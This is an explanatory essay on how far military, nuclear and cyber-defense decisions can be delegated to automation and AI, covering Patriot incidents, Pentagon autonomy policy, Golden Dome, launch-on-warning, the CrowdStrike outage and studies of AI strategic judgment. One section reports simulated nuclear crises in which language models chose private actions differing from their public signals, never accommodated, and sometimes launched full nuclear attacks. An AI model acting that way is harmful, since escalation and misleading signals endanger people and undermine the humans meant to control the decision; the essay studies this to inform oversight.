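He also had a recent reason not to wait. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby and never fired.

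A machine following a rule about altitude might have spared Flight 655, since the ship's data were correct and the people misread them. In 2003, the software was wrong and people had the chance to correct it. Always favoring the machine or always favoring the person would have failed in one of these cases. It makes more sense to ask what the person can see that the machine can't. A Patriot crew in touch with air traffic controllers has independent information about where friendly planes are. A crew that has just the Patriot's own display can only approve or refuse the software's recommendation. The British inquiry noted that the battery in Kuwait was working without its full communications equipment, so its crew had to rely more on the display.

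Neither episode shows how often people or machines get these decisions wrong. Both became famous because they were disasters, and nobody kept comparable records of the times when a crew correctly overruled the software or wrongly held its fire.

### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written at the think tank CSIS before the directive's 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy.

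Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States said at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates. The time available is one of the factors, so a shorter window can justify less human judgment. This weakens the standard in the situations where speed puts the most pressure on people to delegate.

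Weapons that fall under the directive's exemption for time-critical attacks skip the senior review and go through the ordinary acquisition process. Officials still have to record why the exemption applies, and the requirements for testing, legal review and operator training remain. The exemption covers only materiel targets, such as missiles and drones, which removes the risk of a machine selecting a person on foot as a target. Aircraft crews could still be killed through misidentification, as in 2003, when Patriot systems classified friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down.

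The exemption is for "local defense" but allows the weapon to be elsewhere on the network. A Phalanx on a destroyer clearly fits. A shield over a whole country, with interceptors in orbit, is much harder to call local, though someone could cite the phrase "networked defense" to argue that it qualifies.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limit on developing autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires another update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. Over the summer, reporting still described the update as pending and the January 2023 text as the latest version.

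Congress may write parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or stop them, fail-safes that return control to a person, and records of how the system chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses, which would begin to supply the error rates missing from the record of 1988 and 2003. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but this year's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. The Senate's requirements may not survive, because the House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

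### Golden Dome and the automation dial

Golden Dome is a planned American missile shield that would link sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Its program manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in August that military operators would select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", because a fight would come to move faster than people can (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). At a conference on September 14, he said that command can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates (Gopalaswamy and Dant, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026). An operations deputy at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, has asked for a network that responds in milliseconds, according to a report in Argentina's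 La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

The first large-scale tests of the Golden Dome missile defense program concentrated on command-and-control software and on new links between the sensors that find a target and the weapons that hit it, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program, but they object that Guetlein has described a slider without deciding who moves it. The question of who should move it has at least three possible answers, and each has a drawback.

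If the operator on duty raises the level of automation after an attack appears, they have to judge whether the attack is real within the same few seconds. Raising the level then amounts to deciding to fire at hundreds of targets at once.

If the software sets the level of automation itself, for example by raising it when it counts more than ten launches, the response is fast enough. But people then no longer decide how much control they have. An adversary who learned the threshold could also stay just below it or fake enough launches to cross it.

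If leaders switch the system to full automation days ahead, during a political crisis, they have time to deliberate, but the system then spends those days ready to fire on its own. Suppose sensors mistake something harmless, such as space debris, for an attack once every 1,000 days. Ten days of full automation would carry about a 1 percent chance of a false engagement, while ten minutes would carry less than 1 in 100,000. The risk would probably be higher in a crisis, because both sides would be moving forces and testing each other's defenses. Advance authorization by leaders still seems the least bad of the three options, provided it expires within hours unless someone renews it.

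Splitting the decision in two removes part of the difficulty. In a large attack, as Gopalaswamy and Dant describe it, the system has to work out which interceptor should take which missile and which missiles to leave for later defenses. Even a commander with unlimited time would give that job to a computer, because people are bad at matching hundreds of missiles with hundreds of interceptors. But to judge whether the launches are an attack at all, a commander with more time could call other governments or look at data from other sensors. Speed is the only reason to automate that judgment, so people should keep it for as long as time allows.

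Gopalaswamy and Dant's own examples of failure also separate the two. In January 2024 an enemy drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, at the same time as a friendly drone. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three American soldiers. Faster and better identification might have saved them. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them and had time to respond, but nobody there had the authority to act, and automation would not have given it to them.

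Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model for advance rules. There, a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds, without a person, under rules that Israel wrote beforehand and tested against thousands of real launches. The comparison is only partly convincing because a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false interception could destroy another country's satellite launch. Also, no country has thousands of real intercontinental missile attacks to test its rules against.

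The first version of Golden Dome may need less automation than the full one. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the stage due in 2028 will focus on attacks by smaller hostile states and on "decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that this stage could consist largely of the existing interceptors in Alaska plus Patriots and similar batteries. The Alaskan interceptors hit warheads as they coast through space, which lasts around 20 minutes on an intercontinental flight, so people have far longer to decide than they would in the boost phase. But a decapitation strike would target the people with the authority to set the level of automation, so they would have to pass that authority down before the attack.

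Cost also works against human approval. Arms Control Today reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a shield that fully met the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein expects his program to cost $185 billion over ten. A program manager under that budget pressure has a reason to remove a 30-second pause for human approval rather than pay for the extra interceptors that would allow it.

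### Why people keep the nuclear launch decision

Launch on warning is also a fast decision, but its consequences make a person's review worth much more. Let *W* be what a country loses by waiting when an attack is real, let *L* be what it loses by launching when the alarm is false, and let *p* be the chance that the alarm is false. Launching before confirmation costs *p* × *L* on average, and waiting costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Launching is better only when

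*p* < *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If starting a nuclear war by mistake were 99 times as bad as losing the missiles on the ground, a country should launch only if the chance of a false alarm were below 1 percent. It is hard to be that sure within a few minutes, because warning systems have failed before. In November 1979, a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on American warning screens. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system wrongly indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

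Weapons that survive a first strike give a president less to lose by waiting. An attacker can destroy missiles in silos because their locations are known, but missile submarines at sea are very hard to find. A president with submarines can wait out an attack and retaliate hours or days later, so there is more time to decide even though the attacker's missiles fly just as fast. If submarines reduce *W* to a tenth of its former value, the acceptable chance of a false alarm drops from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and launching on warning becomes much harder to justify.

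This remedy works only if leaders plan to wait. A country that keeps its silo missiles ready to launch on warning still puts its president under the six-minute deadline, even if it has the submarines. The remedy also does little for missile defense, because firing later can't undo the damage from a missed intercept.

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system it built in the 1980s. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the military command, it would pass the authority to launch to a small team of officers in a protected bunker. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to act on an ambiguous warning. On his account, delegating launch authority in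 advance gave leaders more time to decide whether to launch, and officers still performed the last step. His argument depends on the sensors, since a sensor error could give the officers that authority when nobody had attacked.

A government might also automate retaliation to make its nuclear threats more credible, a reason separate from speed or better judgment. An adversary who doubts that a leader would order a nuclear strike may still believe that a machine would launch one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats that rely on automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. To gain this advantage, a government would have to make it difficult for itself to call off a strike after a false alarm.

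So far, governments have said they want people to keep making the decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of verification and does not cover AI that analyzes warnings or recommends responses. If an AI system rated an attack as certain and recommended one response, a president would have a few minutes to disagree. The resulting decision could comply with the statement even if the president's approval was only nominal, given without any real check.

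In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. Guidance under it barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The public text of the 2026 memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it orders a new governance policy and a classified annex. The Senate committee's draft would restore part of the rule by law, prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Liang notes that the draft omits a ban, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand in a separate bill, on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

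### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

If a government let an AI decide in a nuclear crisis, the decision would come faster, but people might not want the one it made. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders of nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally a random accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The other side couldn't tell whether such a move was deliberate.

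Twelve games had an explicit deadline and nine were open-ended. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games against the other models but only 33 percent of those with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with deadlines. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but ready to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose.

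The percentages come from only a few games. The reported totals imply that Claude won six of six open-ended games and two of six with deadlines, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as either model's would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. The two results aren't independent, because the models played each other in six of the games. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, including what the two sides were fighting over. The evidence that deadlines changed the models' choices is therefore only suggestive. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

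The deadlines also differ from a decision window because they limited how long the crisis would last, while the models went through the same assessment and forecasting steps on every turn. The games show that a model with enough time to think can still become more aggressive when it expects to lose by waiting. Automation removes human slowness but not this incentive, which also pushes a president toward launching on warning. Forces that can survive a first strike weaken the incentive for a person, and for an AI too, at least if it responds to the change as a sensible person would.

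Across all the games, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led to escalation than to compliance. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The models had no cities to lose, and the games included no human players for comparison, so the results can't show that a real leader would have done better. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models facing a simulated crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

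## Which cyber defense decisions cannot wait for a person?

Some decisions in cyber defense leave people only minutes or seconds to act. Most of those are easy to undo, so a cautious plan for delegating decisions to AI can start with them. For example, a company's security team can reconnect a laptop that it wrongly cut off from the network, whereas a Patriot crew can't undo hitting the wrong plane.

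### Before an intruder gets in

Software companies and researchers regularly disclose flaws that attackers could use. Most of these flaws get a number in a public catalog called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Defenders then try to install a fix, called a patch, before attackers exploit the flaw. The time to exploit is the gap between disclosure and exploitation, and published estimates of it vary widely.

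The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* (2026), the site shows the average time to exploit a vulnerability falling from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The Cipher Brief relied on the same site for its argument from speed and cited a projection that the average will reach one minute by 2028.

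Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a much longer gap between CVE publication and exploitation, with a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data about exploited flaws, and he studied 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23 percent of these flaws by the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025.

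Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for paying clients, estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of 7 days before a patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This average can come out before the patch date even when attackers exploit most flaws after it. If they exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is 7 days before the patch.

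The Zero Day Clock's numbers have further problems. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a critical review of the site, points out that it defines time to exploit in two ways, as the time until someone confirms an attack and as the time until a working exploit becomes available. The site also starts counting at CVE publication, which can come long after people first learn of a flaw, so some flaws look like zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before anyone discloses them) when they aren't. The site listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database that the blogger works on, listed 89. The blogger has an interest in the comparison, but Garrity also told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws appear in public advisories and come under attack before they get a CVE number.

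Exploitation in recent years can also look faster than it is. A count made in July 2026 includes flaws disclosed that June only if attackers exploited them quickly. This affects any tracker that sorts flaws by disclosure date. Garrity's median is based on when evidence of exploitation appeared, which avoids the problem but mixes in old flaws.

His figures are a better guide to patching than a single average because they show how widely the window varies. Nearly a quarter of exploited flaws leave no time to patch, while half leave more than 80 days. Most flaws are not known to have been exploited. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4 percent of the number of new CVEs, which implies about 35,000 new CVEs, or nearly 200 a day. Much of the pressure to automate patching therefore comes from volume, because most patches could wait but there are too many for people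 to assess.

### After an intruder gets in

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to others on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that it averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells software that detects and stops intrusions, so it benefits when customers think they have little time.

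Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group gaining access to a network and handing that access to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The median fell so far because the first group now often installs the second group's software itself. The figure doesn't measure how quickly intruders typically spread through a network. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off.

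Kutscher reports that the median time intruders spent inside a network before anyone detected them also rose, from 11 days to 14. For espionage cases and North Korean workers who get technology jobs under false identities, it was 122 days. Faster decisions would not have helped during those days, because nobody knew there was a decision to make. Speed matters from when security software raises an alert until somebody contains the intruder. If the alert comes early, defenders may have less than half an hour to act.

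### Six decisions with different windows

The case for automating one security decision may not apply to another. The time windows below are rough estimates, based on the timings above where they apply.

| Decision | Window | How people can undo it | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Seconds to minutes | Unblock it | A website or service is unreachable |
| Isolate a machine | Minutes | Reconnect it | An employee can't work, or a production line stops |
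| Suspend an account | Minutes | Restore access | Somebody can't log in |
| Push a detection update | Usually hours | Withdraw it, unless it has crashed the machines | Many machines fail at once |
| Install a patch | Days for the most dangerous flaws, often weeks for others | Uninstall it, sometimes with difficulty | Other software stops working |
| Retaliate against the attacker | Days or longer | Impossible | Harm to bystanders, or a wider conflict |

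Isolating a machine cuts it off from the rest of the network, usually leaving a connection for the security team. A detection update adds new signs of an attack for security software to look for. Retaliation means attacking the intruder's own systems.

The nuclear launch formula, *W* / (*W* + *L*), shows why isolating a laptop is suitable for early delegation. Suppose an intruder who spreads through the network costs a company $500,000, and half of intruders would spread before an analyst responded. The expected loss from waiting, *W*, is then $250,000. If *L*, the loss from wrongly isolating a laptop, is $100 of work, the company should isolate it even when the chance of a false alarm is as high as 99.96 percent, compared with a limit of 1 percent in the nuclear example.

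These invented numbers don't include the combined effect of many errors. Isolating one laptop takes an hour of work from an employee, but isolating 5,000 in a morning could close the company. An attacker who learned what triggers isolation could cause that deliberately. The company can use bounded pre-authorization, as the ship's captain did, and let the software isolate up to 20 office laptops an hour on its own, but never a machine that runs hospital equipment. A person would have to approve anything beyond that.

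Isolation also gives people more time for the decisions that follow. Somebody still has to work out what the intruder did and decide whether to erase the machine and warn customers. After a four-hour investigation, those decisions might keep only a tenth of their value if the intruder is still moving through the network, but nearly all of it if the software has already isolated the machine. In the earlier model, a quick, reversible action raises *d(T)*, the share of value left after review, for slower, irreversible decisions.

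Retaliation has the weakest case for delegation. Once defenders have contained an intrusion, they lose little by waiting a week to retaliate. Attackers often work through other people's hijacked computers, so an AI that struck back at the apparent source might disable a hospital.

Cautious sequencing and the pressure for speed conflict over missile interception, but in cyber defense they mostly support delegating the same decisions. Blocking, isolating and suspending are the most urgent of the six decisions, and each is easy to reverse and to check afterwards. Detection updates are harder to classify, because a company can withdraw one in seconds but may not be able to undo its effects.

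### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a detection update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and they began to crash. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of those devices ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries, and emergency call systems failed. A statement in *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a hearing on the outage, cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in losses by the insurance company Parametrix.

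CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It released new versions of the program in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection updates, called Rapid Response Content, went through automated checks but skipped those stages so that the company could respond to new threats quickly. CrowdStrike sent 10 to 12 of them a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

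The error was small. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the format for this kind of update had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. In earlier tests and updates the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never had to look at the missing value. The July update was the first to require a specific match there. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist and crashed, and Windows crashed too because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's automated checker had approved the update because it was written to expect 21 values.

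CrowdStrike's engineers wrote this update, and the company, not an AI, decided to release it because it trusted the checker and similar updates had worked before. The case is still relevant to delegation because the need for speed had led the company to skip the safeguard that would probably have caught the error. This update wasn't urgent. It was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, but it went through the fast channel because all updates of its type did.

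Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but the crashed ones couldn't simply download the correction. At first, staff had to repair each machine by hand, according to *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) by CIS, a nonprofit that helps American state and local governments with security. CrowdStrike and CIS enabled an automated repair for CIS's customers on July 23, and by July 29 about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. Cautious sequencing therefore depends on whether people can undo an action's effects, not only on whether they can withdraw the instruction.

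In 2007, a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, also crashed Windows computers. According to the hearing record, Symantec afterwards released updates incrementally and built a way to automatically restore computers to a working state.

### What an hour's delay would have cost

CrowdStrike now sends detection updates to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups. It collects data from each group for a while before moving on, and withdraws the update if something goes wrong. Customers can choose to receive updates early, at the normal time or not at all.

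If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If losses were proportional to the number of crashes, they would have been around $54 million instead of $5.4 billion. Starting with its own computers would have been better still, since the fault affected machines as soon as they used the new instructions. Testing the update on even ten machines would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

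Delaying an update that only collected information would have done almost no harm. Some updates help stop attacks in progress, so a fairer test is whether delaying every update by an hour would be worthwhile. CrowdStrike sends 11 updates a day, or about 40,000 in ten years. If delaying all of them prevented one $5.4 billion outage in that time, it would save about $135,000 per update. At the earlier figure of $500,000 per breach, the delays would have to cause about three extra breaches a day to cancel that benefit. If such an outage would otherwise happen only once in fifty years, that threshold would fall to a little more than one extra breach every two days.

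Nobody has published the number of breaches that an hour's delay would cause, and one outage is little evidence of how often outages happen. But CrowdStrike stopped sending these updates for nearly three weeks after the outage, until August 7. It had little choice, and CIS warned that Falcon would gradually lose effectiveness without them. Still, a company that can suspend updates for that long can usually delay them for an hour. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day after it changed the process, so testing in stages didn't stop it from updating Falcon often.

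In a real emergency, the company could shorten the test to ten minutes instead of skipping it. Staged release can still miss a fault that appears only after a day, or one that affects few machines. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a test on 1,000 machines has a 63 percent chance of finding it, and a test on 5,000 has a 99 percent chance.

A person doesn't have to study each update, because results from the test machines replace most of that review. The same method could limit an AI system that changes security settings across a company. The system could change ten computers immediately and the other 10,000 only if those ten kept working.

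### What security chiefs disagreed about

At the RSA cybersecurity conference in March 2026, security executives argued about how much to automate. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud and head of its security products, called the idea of human-led defense "long gone" because AI agents attack too fast. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's chief information security officer, said his company had already removed people from "some high-confidence use cases."

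Emma Smith, who has the same job at Vodafone, gave a different reason. She said companies rely least on controls that depend on human behavior and most on automated ones that they can prove over time. She concluded that human review won't work in the long term for operations at scale. Her argument is about volume and reliability, so it would apply even if attackers moved slowly.

Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, said many organizations' security isn't mature enough to support more employees, let alone AI in control. David Boda, head of security at the British bank Nationwide Building Society, said he wouldn't let an AI agent lead his defenses today, but that it was his job to make that possible in the future because criminals will use the technology too.

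Khalfan and Boda may disagree less than they seem to, because a company can let software handle a few well-understood cases and still refuse to let an agent run the whole defense. Yalon's objection is harder to answer, even for simple actions. A company that doesn't know which of its machines run critical equipment can't tell the software which ones to leave alone. More speed doesn't fix that, so such a company should inventory its machines before it automates isolation.

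Randall Degges of Snyk, another company that sells code security tools, suggested a way to decide when to remove the person. Companies would log each of the AI's decisions, have a person judge whether they would have done the same, and calculate how often the two agree. Companies would become more confident about removing the person as agreement approached 100 percent.

An overall agreement score could be misleading. Suppose a person agrees with 9,900 of an AI's 10,000 decisions, but 80 of the 100 disagreements involve the 200 decisions about critical servers. The overall score is 99 percent, while the score for critical servers is 60 percent. Companies would need a separate score and threshold for each kind of decision. An 80 percent score might be enough for isolating laptops, but even 99.9 percent might not justify automatic retaliation. The score also doesn't show whether the person or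 the AI was right when they disagreed, so someone has to check what happened.

### Does human review ensure defeat?

The Cipher Brief article says that a human review step that seemed prudent in 2020 is now, in some contexts, "the step that ensures we lose." In its example, an adversary's AI finds a flaw and exploits it within minutes, while the defender's AI proposes a patch that has to wait for a person to approve it.

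For most companies, patching is a weak example of a decision that cannot wait for a person. Garrity cites a new directive from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, that calls for patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. An hour of human review would take about 1.4 percent of that time. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security vendor's summary of Verizon's annual breach report, reports that organizations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If a company needs 30 days to install a patch, removing an hour of review won't help much. Faster approval also doesn't help when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists.

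The argument for skipping human review is stronger if an AI can find a flaw, write a fix and test it within minutes, because review could then account for most of the delay. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which sells real-time alerts, gave the example of React2Shell at a London conference in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the defender can automatically block outside connections to the vulnerable program while a person reviews the patch. The block may interrupt a service for an hour, but people can lift it at any time, and it removes most of the reason to skip the review.

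The case for acting without waiting for a person is strongest when containing an intruder. If an intruder takes 29 minutes to move beyond the first compromised machine and an analyst needs 40 minutes to respond at night, requiring approval before isolating that machine will often let the intruder spread. The analyst can still review the isolation afterwards and reverse it. Slowik called human-only defense "doomed to fail" but expected people to keep making decisions with AI's help.

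Kutscher's account of 2025 also suggests that human review is not the main reason defenders lose. He writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. This may change as attackers' tools improve. A company could prepare by automating isolation now, while keeping people in charge of patches to critical systems until it has evidence that the software handles them well.

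## Does AI judge better than people on strategy and policy?

Judgment-driven pressure to delegate rests on the belief that AI judges better than people, which is hard to check for strategic decisions. A company can find out within weeks whether its security software isolates the right laptops, but it may wait years to find out whether buying a competitor was a good idea. By then, so much else has changed that nobody can say how much the purchase contributed.

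### Why strategic decisions are hard to score

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, describe strategic decisions as commitments of resources that shape a company's long-term performance. These decisions involve interdependent choices and are only partly reversible. Their results come late and depend partly on luck, and there is often no precedent.

Companies also make few of these decisions. Suppose a board chooses well 60 percent of the time and an AI chooses well 70 percent of the time. If each made ten decisions, the board would have the better record about 24 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need roughly 350 decisions from each. A board that makes five large acquisitions a decade would take about 700 years to make that many.

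That calculation only works if somebody can tell which decisions were good. A company's profits might rise 5 percent after a merger, but without the merger they might have risen 8 percent, or fallen. People also disagree about what a decision was meant to achieve. Shareholders may call the merger a success because profits rose, while employees call it a failure because 2,000 people lost their jobs.

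Researchers therefore measure something easier, such as how investors rate a business plan, what a small firm earns over a few months, how a player scores in a simulated company, or whether a forecast comes true within weeks.

### Predicting outcomes and choosing among values

Suppose a government is considering a lower speed limit, and an AI predicts that it would prevent 10 deaths a year and add a million hours to people's journeys. Researchers could check both numbers, at least roughly, a few years later. But they couldn't check in the same way whether preventing one death is worth 100,000 hours of other people's time, because that isn't a prediction.

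Better forecasts can still settle some political arguments. If a minister opposes the limit because she expects it to save one life a year, good evidence that it would save 10 might change her mind. But if she already expects it to save 10 and still thinks that isn't worth the delay, a more accurate AI forecast won't settle the argument.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) splits decisions further. Prediction is estimating what is likely to happen, and evaluation is assessing how well an option meets some criterion. Organizational judgment is working out which considerations matter and what to conclude from them, and authorization is deciding whether they justify committing money or people. Hill argues that AI could make evaluation take very little effort without making judgment or authorization any easier. The introduction to a journal issue on the subject, *Can AI Do Strategy?*,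 similarly separates whether AI could make strategic decisions from whether it should.

When an AI recommends an action, it relies on a forecast and on values that the company using it may not have chosen. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied this problem at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. AI companies train their models toward values such as safety and honesty before selling access to them. Customers can change the instructions they give a model but not that training.

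Park tested four models on 20 decisions with two options each, and on ranking the interests of different groups. The models included Meta's Llama both before and after this training. After training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Its implied priorities among the groups also shifted. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, but Park had no versions of them from before this training, so they are only indirect evidence of its effect.

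Park also calculated how hard it is to reverse a recommendation. If a model recommends an option with probability *p* when the question is neutral, its behavior has to move by at least

½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*)))

before it stops favoring that option. The formula uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The distance is 0.51 when *p* is 90 percent and 1.61 when it is 99 percent. If the training allows the model to move by at most 1, a company's instructions might reverse the first recommendation but could never reverse the second.

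This rigidity can be useful, because the same limits stop a model from recommending something dangerous. But directors who let an AI choose acquisitions might also adopt somebody else's view of how much employees matter compared with shareholders. More accurate forecasts wouldn't fix that, and a forecasting score can't support Adelstein's hope that AIs will be more virtuous than people.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

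The first experiments used AI models that are now outdated. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten applications to a European startup accelerator, a program that gives new companies money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They then showed 250 people with investment experience either the entrepreneur's version or the AI's version of each plan, without saying which it was.

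On average, the evaluators rated the AI's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs', a small difference. All of the gain came from plans that the accelerator had rejected. The AI's versions of those plans scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, about half the gap between rejected and accepted plans.

The researchers corrected the entrepreneurs' grammar and spelling, so tidier writing probably doesn't explain the result. But the evaluators judged documents, and nobody built the companies. The entrepreneurs had also already chosen which problem to solve, which may be the most important strategic decision a new company makes.

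In a second study, the same researchers had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the investors who judged the competition, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This agreement doesn't show that GPT-3.5 or the investors were right, because both could be wrong in the same way.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. Half received an adviser on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed the owners about their revenues and profits four times over the next two months.

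The AI adviser had no clear average effect. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. Owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median lost nearly 10 percent because of the adviser, while those doing better than the median may have gained about 15 percent. The evidence for the loss was stronger than for the gain.

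The working paper attributed this difference to weaker owners asking about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead found that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The adviser usually offered three to five suggestions at a time, so the owners had to choose among them.

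In the Kenyan study, owners chose which AI advice to follow, so the result doesn't show how an AI acting alone would do. Letting the AI choose might have helped weak owners if they had picked the wrong suggestions, but it would have removed strong owners' advantage if they had succeeded by ignoring bad ones.

A third experiment, at the University of Cambridge in 2024, had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o run a car company in a computer game. The 344 participants were students and executives at a South Asian bank. Players had to raise the company's value without being fired by a simulated board. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that GPT-4o beat people on profitability and market share but coped badly with sudden shocks. The board fired GPT-4o sooner than the students, according to heise online's *AI as boss*, and the executives also outlasted it, according to TechSpot.

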